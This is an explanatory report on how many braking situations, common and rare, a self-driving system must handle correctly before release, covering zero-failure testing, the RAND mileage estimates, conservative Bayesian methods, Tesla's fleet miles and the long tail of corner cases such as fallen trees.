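# Rare events in autonomous driving: how many braking situations a system must get right before release

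## The braking task, levels of automation and what release means

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Tesla already sells cars that can steer and brake with its Full Self-Driving software, but the driver has to keep watching. Alphabet's Waymo has carried passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020, in a limited set of cities. Both kinds of car have to brake many times on an ordinary trip, and much of their safety depends on doing so reliably.

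In this report, each of those occasions is a braking situation. A red light is the most obvious example. A car driving in a city meets red lights all day. They look much alike, and engineers put them where drivers will see them. A tree lying across the road is also a braking situation, but a car may drive millions of miles before it meets one. Fallen trees all look different, and maps don't show them.

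A company can measure how well a system stops at red lights largely by counting the lights it meets and the times it fails to stop. This gives a failure rate per situation, the chance that the system handles one braking situation wrongly. Even a large fleet meets too few fallen trees for counting to work well, so the company has to rely on staged tests, simulation, and the argument that a system which stops for other large objects will also stop for a fallen tree. Pooling the two cases hides the difference between them. If a fleet meets ten million red lights and ten fallen trees, stops at every light and hits every tree, it has still handled 99.9999% of its braking situations correctly.

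### From detection to a stop

Braking for something takes five steps, and each can go wrong separately.

1. **Detect.** Cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) have to pick up the light or the tree at all.
2. **Interpret.** The system has to work out that the red lamp governs its own lane, or that the dark shape is a trunk and not a shadow.
3. **Predict.** A yellow light will probably be red by the time the car arrives. The tree will stay put, but the van behind may not stop in time.
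4. **Decide.** The car can brake gently, brake hard or steer around.
5. **Act.** The brakes and tyres have to deliver the deceleration that the decision assumed.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference for this vocabulary, groups most of these steps under "object and event detection and response". Some newer systems combine the steps in a single trained network, so engineers can't inspect each one separately, but the steps still describe what has to go right.

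All of this uses up road. Highway engineers estimate how much with a short formula, which appears in TxDOT's *Sight Distance*, part of the Texas transportation department's guidance on road design:

d = 1.47Vt + 1.075V²/a

Here d is the stopping distance in feet, V the speed in miles per hour, t the seconds between sighting the object and applying the brakes, and a the deceleration in feet per second squared. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking starts, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 40 mph, with the design values of 2.5 seconds and 11.2 ft/s², the car travels 147 feet before braking and another 153.6 feet before it stops, a total of about 301 feet, or 92 metres. At 80 mph the braking distance is four times as long, because it grows with the square of speed.

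These are cautious numbers, since roads have to suit wet surfaces and drivers who react slowly. According to *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a chapter of a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the average driver reacts in 1.1 seconds, brakes harder than the design value, and needs only about 165 feet to stop from 40 mph.

For an automated car, t is the time the software spends on the first four steps, plus any delay in the brakes. At 40 mph, the car travels 59 feet in each second of that time. Suppose a tree comes into view 200 feet ahead, around a bend. If the car brakes at the design rate, it has about 0.8 seconds to detect the tree, interpret it and commit to stopping. FHWA puts an emergency stop at 0.7 g or more for most vehicles (g is the acceleration of gravity), and at 0.7 g the car has about 2.1 seconds. On snow, where FHWA's figure is 0.22 g, braking alone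 takes about 243 feet, so the car must slow down before the bend to stop in time. If the car fails to stop for the tree, the system may have missed it, detected it a second late, or chosen the wrong speed well before the tree came into view.

### Missed and unneeded braking

Missed braking is when a system fails to brake when it needs to, such as when it runs a red light. Unneeded braking, which drivers often call phantom braking, is when the system brakes without needing to, such as when it stops at a green light because the camera picked up a red light meant for the next lane.

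Avoiding missed braking conflicts with avoiding unneeded braking because the system is rarely certain. Suppose it estimates a probability p that the shape ahead is a real obstacle. If a missed braking does harm M and an unneeded one does harm U, braking has the lower expected harm when pM > (1 − p)U, or equivalently when p > U/(U + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as an unneeded braking, the car should brake at any probability above 1%. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases needless stops, and raising it has the opposite effect.

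The rarity of real obstacles makes this worse. If a car passes 100,000 harmless shadows, bags and overhanging branches for every real obstruction, and mistakes just one in a thousand of them for an obstruction, it will brake needlessly 100 times for every real obstruction. Braking hard on an open road risks a collision from behind. In a car with a driver, needless braking also prompts the driver to press the accelerator, which is one form of override, where a person in the car takes control from the system.

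The trade-off between the two errors applies to a given system at a given moment, but better sensors and training can reduce both errors at once. Waiting gives the system a better view as the car gets closer, but it leaves less room to stop. Slowing slightly early can partly solve this problem.

An example from SAE International shows how blurred the line between necessary and unnecessary stops can be. A driverless car stops for an object in its lane that seems too big to drive over. A person at a remote centre looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to go on. The stop was unnecessary, but it was probably the right decision given what the system could make out. Any claim about braking needs to count both missed obstacles and unnecessary stops, because a car that stopped for everything would never miss an obstacle but would be unusable.

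### Corner cases, the long tail and the operational design domain

A corner case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary features, that the system may handle wrongly. "Edge case" usually means the same thing. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or too rare in the training data, the recorded driving from which a system learns. By that definition, something common on the road can still be an edge case for a particular car. For example, high-visibility vests would be an edge case if the company had kept its training drives away from construction zones.

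Combinations are harder to spot than strange objects. Koopman compares a stop sign on a fixed pole that a pedestrian is resting a hand on with a stop sign on a loose pole held by a construction worker. The car should stop at the fixed sign, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. It should stay at the worker's sign until the worker turns the sign around. The pole, the person and the sign are all familiar, but the correct braking depends on how they are combined.

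The long tail is the whole mass of such situations, each rare but together common enough to matter. If there were 10,000 kinds of oddity and a car met each kind once in 100 million miles, it would meet one oddity or another every 10,000 miles. (Those figures are only for illustration; how heavy the real tail is remains a matter of dispute.)

Companies can avoid some rare events by limiting where and when a car drives. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Limits like these can exclude snow, darkness and motorway speeds. They do much less about fallen trees, because a tree can come down without warning on any street with trees along it. A company can keep its cars parked in high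 winds, but it can't keep unexpected objects off the road by excluding them from the domain.

### Who has to respond

If the system misses a tree, whether the car crashes depends partly on whether someone else can brake. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels on roughly this basis, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). The disputed levels are 2, 3 and 4.

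At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver supervises by watching the road and braking for anything the system doesn't. If the car keeps going towards the tree, the driver is responsible for stopping it. The definition allows for events that a Level 2 system cannot recognise, and the standard doesn't class a temporary lapse caused by such a built-in limit as a system failure.

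At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its domain. The person may look away but has to be ready to take over on request, and the system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. That leaves enough time for the person to handle a crash scene visible well ahead, but not a tree in the road 200 feet away, because a car at 40 mph travels 176 feet in three seconds. A Level 3 system has to brake for the tree by itself.

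At Level 4 the system also has to handle its own failures. When it can't continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, the standard's term for a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. Everyone aboard is a passenger and can be asleep. Staff elsewhere may provide remote assistance by giving the software information or advice, such as confirming that a bag in the road is empty, but the software keeps driving.

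SAE International defines these levels by the roles that the design gives the person and the system, not by how well they perform them, and leaves it to the manufacturer to state a feature's level. A Level 4 car therefore remains Level 4 even if it runs red lights. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it acts only for a moment, so a car can be very good at stopping for obstacles and still count as Level 0.

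### Three meanings of release

When a company says it is ready to release a self-driving system, it may mean supervised use, a driverless service, or a car with no pedals or steering wheel. Each requires different evidence.

In supervised use, safety depends on how well the system and the driver perform together. If the system misses one braking situation in 10,000 and the driver catches 99 of every 100 misses, together they fail once in a million situations. This calculation assumes that drivers stay just as alert when they rarely have to intervene, which may well be false, so the company has to produce evidence about drivers as well as software.

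Without a driver, no one in the car can catch the one braking situation in 10,000 that the system misses. If a city car meets 50 braking situations an hour, it will miss one every 200 hours, and a busy taxi drives that long in a couple of weeks. A good record with a supervising driver doesn't show that the system is safe without one unless the company can work out what would have happened each time the driver stepped in. The operator has other protections, such as its choice of streets and weather, and its remote staff. Because of these staff, Koopman regards today's robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human, and notes that staff may have to make even routine judgments, such as whether a traffic light is red.

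Removing a car's manual controls raises legal as well as technical issues. Waymo has not needed the kind of federal exemption that Amazon's Zoox had to seek for a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, because Waymo's cars keep conventional controls (Quartz, 2026). In July 2026 the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), exempted Zoox for two years from parts of eight safety standards, including the one on brake systems. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) describes a June proposal to end the pedal requirement for all vehicles built only for automated driving. The rule was still pending on 30 July, when ABC News covered the Zoox decision in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

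Removing the pedals makes little difference to braking for the tree, because a passenger in the back of a Waymo wouldn't brake for it either. But without pedals, nobody can climb in and drive a stranded car off a level crossing, and no test driver can sit ready to brake during development. So the company has to show that the car reaches a safe stop after its own faults, including a loss of main power, and that somebody can recover it from wherever it stops.

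The legal test is looser than any of this. NHTSA asked whether the Zoox car's overall safety level is at least equal to that of a car that meets every standard. A car could therefore pass while being worse than people at handling fallen trees, provided it was enough better at something common. NHTSA seems to have addressed part of the remaining doubt by imposing conditions. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists remote assistants on duty at all times, no driving in adverse weather, monthly reports that include traffic citations, and a means of ordering the whole fleet to stop. The firm also describes a draft bill on driverless commercial vehicles that would come closer to requiring proof for each situation. Manufacturers would have to write a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human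 driver. It would have to explain how the system detects pedestrians and other vulnerable road users and recognises the limits of its domain.

None of these tests sets the number of braking situations, common and rare, that a system must get right before each kind of release. It is also unclear how much of the expected benefit of autonomy a car delivers if people still have to step in, from the driver's seat or a remote centre, for something as routine as a red light.

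## How many faultless braking situations would prove a failure rate

Suppose a company wants to show that its car runs no more than one red light in a million. A thousand faultless stops would prove very little, because a car that runs one red light in 10,000, a hundred times the target rate, would still have about a 90% chance of making all thousand stops. The company needs a run of faultless stops so long that a car with a higher failure rate than the target would be unlikely to complete it.

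### The zero-failure test

Say the system handles each braking situation wrongly with probability p, and the outcome of one situation has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets n situations right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses a confidence level C, commonly 95%, and looks for the n at which that chance has fallen to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, a tester needs about 3/p faultless braking situations for 95% confidence, 4.6/p for 99%, and 0.7/p for 50%.

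Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true failure rate has a 95% chance of being below p.

Real systems sometimes fail, and each failure the tester allows lengthens the test. If the tester allows one failure, n must be about 4.7/p, so that a system with failure rate p would have at most one failure only 5% of the time. Allowing two failures raises n to about 6.3/p. The tester should fix this allowance before starting. If a company plans a run of 3/p, has one failure, and then extends the run to 4.7/p, it gets two chances to pass, and a system with failure rate p will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

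### Red lights and fallen trees

The inputs in these two cases are illustrative.

If the target for red lights is one failure in a million stops, the company needs about 3 million stops without a failure, or 4.7 million with one failure. If its cars stop at one red light per mile, 3 million stops would take 3 million miles of driving. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would cover that distance in 50 days.

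For fallen trees, even a much looser target of one failure in a hundred requires 299 clean encounters, according to the formula. If a car meets a fallen tree once every 10 million miles, that many encounters would take about 3 billion miles of driving, or about 137 years for the same hundred cars.

So the target for trees is 10,000 times looser but still takes 1,000 times as much driving. The miles required at 95% confidence are roughly 3/(p × r), where r is the number of such situations per mile, which is tiny for trees. A company with an ordinary test fleet can prove its handling of routine situations by counting faultless ones, but not its handling of rare situations.

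Rare situations matter because there are many kinds of them. A car that meets a tree in the road once every 10 million miles, and hits one in a hundred of them, hits a tree once in a billion miles. With a thousand kinds of rare situation, each as rare and as badly handled, the car would fail once in a million miles. A company could test that total rate by counting failures, since 3 million miles without a failure would bound it at one per million miles. But the company would still know almost nothing about any one kind, and the result would apply to other roads only if they had much the same mix of rare situations, which is doubtful if the tail is heavy.

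### How often drivers brake, and for what

Brake makers have measured how often cars brake because they need to know how much wear to design for. ISO's *Road vehicles — Field load specification for brake actuation and modulation systems* (2026) draws mainly on more than a million vehicles with over 70 billion km of driving between them. Its estimate for an average driver is 625,000 brake applications on the move over a vehicle life of 300,000 km, or about 3.4 a mile. Mamakos, Arndt and colleagues (2019), in *Physical Characterization of Brake-Wear Particles in a PM10 Dilution Tunnel*, used a test cycle that other engineers had derived from 740,000 km of driving in five world regions. It has 303 brakings in 192 km, or about 2.5 a mile. The two figures agree fairly well, given that they come from different data. A brake application isn't quite the same as a braking situation, though, because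 a driver may press the pedal three times for one queue.

Neither source counts red lights separately, but the ISO figures allow a rough estimate. For a car at the 99th percentile of use, the standard's figure is 480,000 stops to a standstill, about 2.6 a mile, including stops for both lights and traffic. About 181,000 of these last between ten seconds and three minutes, which is about how long a red light holds a car, though many queues do too. That is roughly one a mile, so one red light a mile is a reasonable guess for a car used in heavy traffic but too high for an average one. The average driver brakes about 40% as often as the heavy user. If stops at lights scale the same way, 3 million of them would take about 8 million miles of average driving, which a modest fleet could still cover.

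The standard's heavy user brakes 1.6 million times while moving, and nine in ten of those brakings are at 0.2 g or less. Only 687, or about one in 2,300, are above 0.7 g, the level at which FHWA's emergency stops begin. A long record of faultless braking therefore consists mostly of gentle braking.

Cars brake automatically for pedestrians less often than they meet red lights but more often than they meet fallen trees. In a study of drivers who had Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, LeBlanc found that the cars' pedestrian braking acted about once per 590,000 miles, mostly on private and residential roads at low speed. At that rate, collecting 299 activations as test cases would take about 176 million miles. A driverless car would face such situations more often, because attentive drivers in LeBlanc's study had usually braked before the automatic system needed to.

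### How well people do at red lights

Crashes involving red-light running killed 1,086 people in the United States in 2023 and injured more than 135,000, according to Hu's *Red light running*, a summary for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Half of those killed were pedestrians, cyclists or people in vehicles that the red-light runners hit.

Estimating how often human drivers fail per situation takes a guess, because nobody counts the drivers who meet a red light and stop. Hu cites an analysis of 19 intersections without cameras, in four states, where drivers ran the light 3.2 times an hour per intersection. If 1,000 cars an hour met a red light at each one, a plausible assumption for a busy intersection, drivers ran about one red light in 300. A company could show that its car beats that rate with fewer than 1,000 faultless stops. The target of one failure in a million is about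 3,000 times stricter than this estimated human rate.

This comparison slightly favors the machine because most human violations are slight. In *Engineering Countermeasures to Reduce Red-Light-Running*, Bonneson, Zimmerman and Brewer (2002) report that about 85% occur within the first 1.5 seconds of red, when cross traffic has barely started to move. Software that misreads a traffic light might enter the intersection at any point in the red phase. If only the later entries count, the human rate falls to about one in 2,000, and the company still needs only about 6,000 clean stops.

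Proving that a car causes fewer deaths at red lights than human drivers do takes billions of miles. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, reports that Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. That makes one red-light death per 2.8 billion miles and one red-light injury per 22 million. A zero-failure test against those rates would take about 67 million miles for injuries and 8 billion for deaths. Counting can therefore show with relatively little driving that a car obeys red lights, but not that the few lights it does run are no deadlier than the ones people run.

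### The RAND calculation

People still use Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's 2016 study, published at RAND, a US research organisation, as a starting point. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted its abstract at length in December 2025, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, while weighing arguments about how fast to expand driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure test to miles instead of braking situations, and then asked two harder questions. Each cell of the table gives the miles needed and, in brackets, how long 100 cars would take to cover them, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

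| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures, that the rate is at most the human one (95% confidence) | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| What the rate is, to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
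| That the rate is 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top row is 3/p, where p is the number of failures per mile. The middle row is based on how many failures a tester must observe to estimate the rate precisely. An estimate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, failures. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, and a safer car would need even more.

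The bottom row gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if the car really is 20% better than people. Without the 80% requirement, the figure for deaths drops from 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but a car that is 20% better would then have only an even chance of passing. The study's figures of 275 million, 5 billion, 8.8 billion and 11 billion miles are all correct, but they apply to different test requirements. If the car is only 5% better than people, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles. All these calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed, although US deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

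Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving, at least for deaths and injuries. The mileages in their table are still arithmetically correct, but their estimates of how many years the driving would take are badly out of date. In 2016 the leading fleet was Google's, with 55 cars and about 1.3 million miles, and fleets have since grown enormously.

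The website Driverless Future raises objections that more driving wouldn't settle. The main one is that deaths, injuries and minor crashes go together. A car that rarely has minor crashes is unlikely to have many fatal ones, so a tester can learn a good deal from the right-hand columns of the table long before there is enough data for the deaths column. This seems sound for failures with a common cause, such as late braking in traffic. It is weaker for the tree, because a car could build up an excellent record of avoiding minor crashes by handling lights and queues well, and that record would contain almost nothing about large objects lying across the lane.

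Driverless Future also argues that miles are a poor unit. Interstate highways carry about a quarter of US traffic but only about 12% of fatal crashes, so a company can accumulate easy miles there. The site suggests counting the intersections a car has passed instead. Counting braking situations is more specific still, because a mile of empty motorway may contain none.

### Counting unneeded braking

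Unneeded braking needs a separate count. The system has many more chances to make this mistake, because it has to decide not to brake at every moment of ordinary driving.

Suppose a system judges ten times a second whether the road ahead is clear. At 30 mph a mile takes 120 seconds, so the system makes 1,200 judgements a mile. If the company will accept one false stop per 100,000 miles, and any single wrong judgement triggers a stop, the system may make only one such error in 120 million judgements. That rate would be very hard to achieve for a perception system that relies on machine learning.

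It is also misleading, because consecutive judgements aren't independent trials. The same shadow appears in frame after frame, and a system that mistakes it for an obstacle once will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. If each doubtful shape stays in view for five seconds, the system judges 24 shapes a mile instead of 1,200, and the allowance becomes one error in 2.4 million shapes.

Designers can also make the system wait until several frames agree. If errors in different frames were independent, a system that required three frames in a row to agree could be wrong in one frame in about 490 and still meet the target. If the errors were perfectly correlated, waiting would not help. Real systems fall between these two cases, and the degree of correlation has to be measured.

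The same correlation weakens the evidence from clean driving, since 360 million clean frames may amount to only a few million independent tests. Counting false stops per mile is safer than counting frames. Under the zero-failure test, 300,000 miles without a false stop would show a rate below one per 100,000 miles.

That assumes someone can tell which stops were false. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine this problem for a safety monitor that either allows the car's plan or intervenes. When the monitor allows the plan, later sensor records show whether that was right. But an intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car had to brake. Someone then has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in simulation,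 and the result depends partly on how the simulation models other drivers.

### What the zero-failure test assumes

The 3/p rule assumes that braking situations are independent, that they all come from the same distribution, and that this distribution stays the same after release. None of these assumptions is exactly true.

If the test fleet met its 3 million red lights in one district with 500 signalled junctions, it stopped about 6,000 times at each. Some failures happen by chance on the day, and repeated visits will expose them. Others are caused by the junction itself, for example where a lamp hangs in front of an advertising screen. For these failures the company has run just 500 trials, so it can claim only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.6% of similar junctions would cause the car to fail. In a city with 5,000 junctions, up to about 30 could do so.

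The mix of conditions matters just as much. A system might fail at one light in 10 million normally, but at one in 1,000 when the sun is low behind the lamp. If low sun affects only one test stop in 100,000, the system has about a 72% chance of completing 3 million stops without a failure. On east–west avenues where low sun affects one stop in 500, the same system would fail about twice in a million stops, double the limit that the test was meant to establish. The company's arithmetic would be correct, but its test sample would not represent the conditions on those avenues.

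The red-light test takes fifty days, so a company that updates its software every month would never finish it on any version. Driverless Future presents updates as a reason for optimism, since the company can correct a fault in every car at once or ground the whole fleet, which is impossible with most defective products. This helps limit harm, but it complicates the evidence, because an update that fixes one fault may introduce another, and the failure-free miles were driven on the old version. Discarding all of those miles would be excessive, but counting them in full assumes that the update made the software no less safe, which the company still has to show.

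### Giving credit for evidence from before the road test

The zero-failure test also leaves out what the company knew before the cars went out, from checking parts of the design, running simulations and staging tests. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge through a "prior", a distribution that expresses how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand. But with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an analyst who picks a convenient one may build in optimism without noticing.

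A group of British researchers developed a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. They applied it to road testing in a short paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), and then at length in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). The assessor states only a partial prior belief, such as being 90% sure that the system meets some ambitious engineering goal. Countless priors fit that statement, so the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test and reports that level of confidence.

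With no failures, the worst case turns out to be simple. All of the assessor's optimism sits exactly at the engineering goal, ε, and all of the doubt sits just above the limit p that the company wants to prove. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the system meets the goal, then reaching 95% takes about

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

clean trials. Zhao and colleagues used the human death rate as p and a goal a hundred times better. With θ at 90% they needed 69 million miles without a death, against RAND's 275 million. With θ at 10% they needed 476 million.

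The same formula applies to fallen trees. With a limit of one failure in a hundred, a goal of one in 10,000 and 90% initial confidence, the company needs 76 clean encounters instead of 299. At one tree per 10 million miles, that is still 760 million miles. If the assessor started at 95% confidence, n would be zero, because 95% is the confidence the test is meant to establish. So the method removes most of the road testing, but only if someone can justify being 90% sure before it begins.

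A car might have a separate safety subsystem that only has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. Zhao and colleagues argue that past experience with similar systems could then support a high θ. This argument is stronger for the act of stopping than for the decision to stop, which can depend on recognising that a dark shape is a trunk. Companies rely on machine learning for that kind of task, and the usual proofs of correctness aren't available for it.

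The method can also require far more driving than RAND's approach when failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, chosen to match one of RAND's cases, it required about 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe it is.

Its treatment of updates and new cities is perhaps more useful. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company now releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, which is more than A needed from scratch, because the assessor started with a strong belief that A met the engineering goal but has only a weaker belief that B is no worse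 than A. The same calculation applies if A and B are two cities instead of two versions.

Salako and Muhammad extended the method to systems that can fail by braking needlessly or by failing to brake. The distinction makes no difference to the evidence required until a failure occurs, but then it matters a great deal. In their example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct judgements and then a single error. If the records show which kind of error it was, the assessor needs about 10 trillion further correct judgements to recover 95% confidence. If the records don't distinguish the two kinds, the calculated requirement is about a thousandth of that, which makes the assessor too optimistic. Under a looser starting belief, which allowed that the monitor might never make one of the two kinds of error, a single failure reduced the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later record could restore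 it.

They also allowed for some doubt about independence. Clean driving then raised the worst-case confidence at first but eventually lowered it. A very long clean run might mean the system is good, or that the car has stayed in easy conditions where even a poor system succeeds. The longer the run, the more the second explanation counts in a worst-case analysis. Their results hold only between significant software updates or changes in where the cars drive.

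### Tesla's ten billion miles

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly "10 billion miles of training data" because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes the post. According to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*, he was replying to Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and Rivian, who had written about the gap between a demonstration and a product. Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) pointed out that the post came days after Tesla missed a deadline for unsupervised driving by the end of 2025. The fan site TeslaMagz reports that Musk had earlier linked regulatory approval to a figure of about 6 billion miles. Tesla's fleet had passed 7 billion miles by the time of the new post.

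Tesla's fleet reached 10 billion miles driven with FSD in May. Carscoops puts the total at 10.03 billion miles, including more than 3.7 billion in cities. According to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day, twice the rate at the start of the year. The software in customers' cars still required a supervising driver.

Musk's figure is close to the 8.8 and 11 billion miles in RAND's table, but it measures something different. RAND's miles are test miles, which the car drives itself while the software stays the same. Musk was talking about training data, from which the system learns. More of it may well make the system better, but the zero-failure test can't be used to determine how much is enough. Musk gives no failure rate or confidence level in the post, so it contains no claim that a count of miles could confirm or refute.

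Tesla could, though, treat those miles as a test. At one fallen tree per 10 million miles, its cars would have met about a thousand. A faultless record on all of them would put the failure rate below 0.3%, which would be strong evidence, far better than any test fleet could offer. But the miles cover many versions of the software, and a driver who sees a trunk across the road will usually act before it is clear whether the car has detected it.

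At 29 million miles a day, Tesla's fleet would meet 299 fallen trees in a little over 100 days. Tesla could therefore in principle test a single software version against trees by counting failures, if it left the software unchanged for that long and could determine what each override meant. But the fleet would need about 28 years to meet 299 obstacles of a kind that a car meets once in a billion miles.

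## Why rare driving situations are hard to list in advance

Before a company can count rare obstacles, it has to decide which ones to count as the same kind. Fallen trees, for example, differ in ways that matter for braking, and a car that stops for one may hit another. The calculations so far treat all fallen trees as one kind of braking situation, which a car meets once in 10 million miles.

### What a fallen tree can look like

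An engineer writing test cases for fallen trees would have to consider many variations. The tree may be a bare trunk, a mass of leafy branches, or a trunk propped at windscreen height with clear road beneath it. It may block the whole road, the car's lane, or only part of that lane, and it may have pulled down wires. The car may come upon it in daylight, at dusk or in the dark, on a straight road, around a bend or over a crest, and the surface may be dry, wet or snowy. Other drivers may be absent, waiting in a queue, or going round the tree through the oncoming lane.

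Six features with three values each and one with two give 3⁶ × 2 = 1,458 cases. If all the cases were equally common, a car would meet any given one about once in 14.6 billion miles. Tesla's whole fleet, at 29 million miles a day, would meet it about once in 500 days. Adding a feature for who is directing traffic (nobody, a police officer or a waving bystander) would triple the list to 4,374 cases.

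Many of these cases call for the same action, so the list overstates the problem somewhat. The features also cause trouble at different steps. Darkness makes the tree harder to detect, and a bend leaves less distance to stop. Drivers going round the tree show that there is a way past, but oncoming drivers who do this are in the wrong lane.

A system can avoid much of the list of rare situations by detecting obstacles without identifying them. Lidar measures where surfaces are, and some camera systems estimate which parts of the space ahead are occupied. If something solid fills the lane at bumper height, the car should stop, whatever the object is. Under that rule, a tree trunk, a sofa and a dead cow are one case, and the car's many encounters with parked vans and concrete barriers are evidence of how it will handle all three.

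The rule has gaps, though. A hanging wire may be too thin to reflect much laser light, and a trunk at windscreen height leaves the road surface clear. A car can drive over leafy twigs, so a detector sensitive enough to catch every branch will also make the car brake for a lot of harmless debris. This is the same trade-off between missed and unneeded braking. Once the car has stopped, it still has to get past the obstacle. If the road is half blocked, knowing that the obstacle is a tree with wires in it helps the car decide whether to cross the centre line.

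Operators can also keep their cars parked in bad weather. Waymo said it would pause rides in the Bay Area from 23 November, ahead of Thanksgiving storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). This avoids many fallen trees, downed wires and flooded roads without anyone having to list them in advance.

### A hundred kinds of surprise, or a hundred thousand

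A long list of cases is a problem only if the risk is spread thinly across it. Koopman's slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), illustrate this with two imaginary cars. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and its maker drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem it sees. The cars differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet. The table follows his example and adds a row for the kinds that turn up exactly once.

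| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds that turn up in testing | All 100, about 10 times each | About 1,000 (1%) |
| Kinds that turn up exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, since almost none remain | 1.01 million |

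The two cars have the same safety record before testing. After a billion test miles each, the first is nearly free of surprises, while the second car's surprise rate has fallen by 1%. Halving the second car's rate would take about 69 billion test miles. Cutting it by 90% would take about 230 billion, or nearly 22 years of driving for Tesla's fleet.

Koopman's 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that driving a car and fixing its failures might never make it acceptably safe. The car would also have to recognize when it had met something new, and stay safe while unsure what it was.

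The ceiling argument assumes that the tail is heavy, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. It also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member of a family fixes the rest. General obstacle detection is this kind of fix. The car would then meet each family about once in a billion miles. A billion test miles would expose about 63% of the families, and after the fixes the car would go 2.7 million miles between surprises instead of 1.01 million. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on how big such families are, which the slides don't specify.

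### Estimating what has not turned up yet

A company can get some idea of which of Koopman's two cars its own resembles by checking how often surprises repeat in its log. The same 100 surprises recur in the first car's log, while almost every surprise in the second car's log appears only once.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this into a formula during their wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and Good published it in 1953. If a log has n records, and f₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next record will be of a new kind is about

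f₁ / n

If we remove one record from the log, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when that kind appears only once in the full log. So f₁/n is the share of records whose kind appears nowhere else in the log, and the chance that the next record is of a new kind should be about the same.

Suppose a company's fleet has logged 200 objects in the road, of 45 kinds, and 30 of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next object is of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%. *STADS* (2018), a paper that applies this formula to software testing, also uses its inverse. Here the inverse is 200/30, so the company should expect to meet about seven more objects before one of a new kind. If its cars meet an object every 50,000 miles, that is around 330,000 miles. For Koopman's two cars, the formula gives chances of practically zero and 99%.

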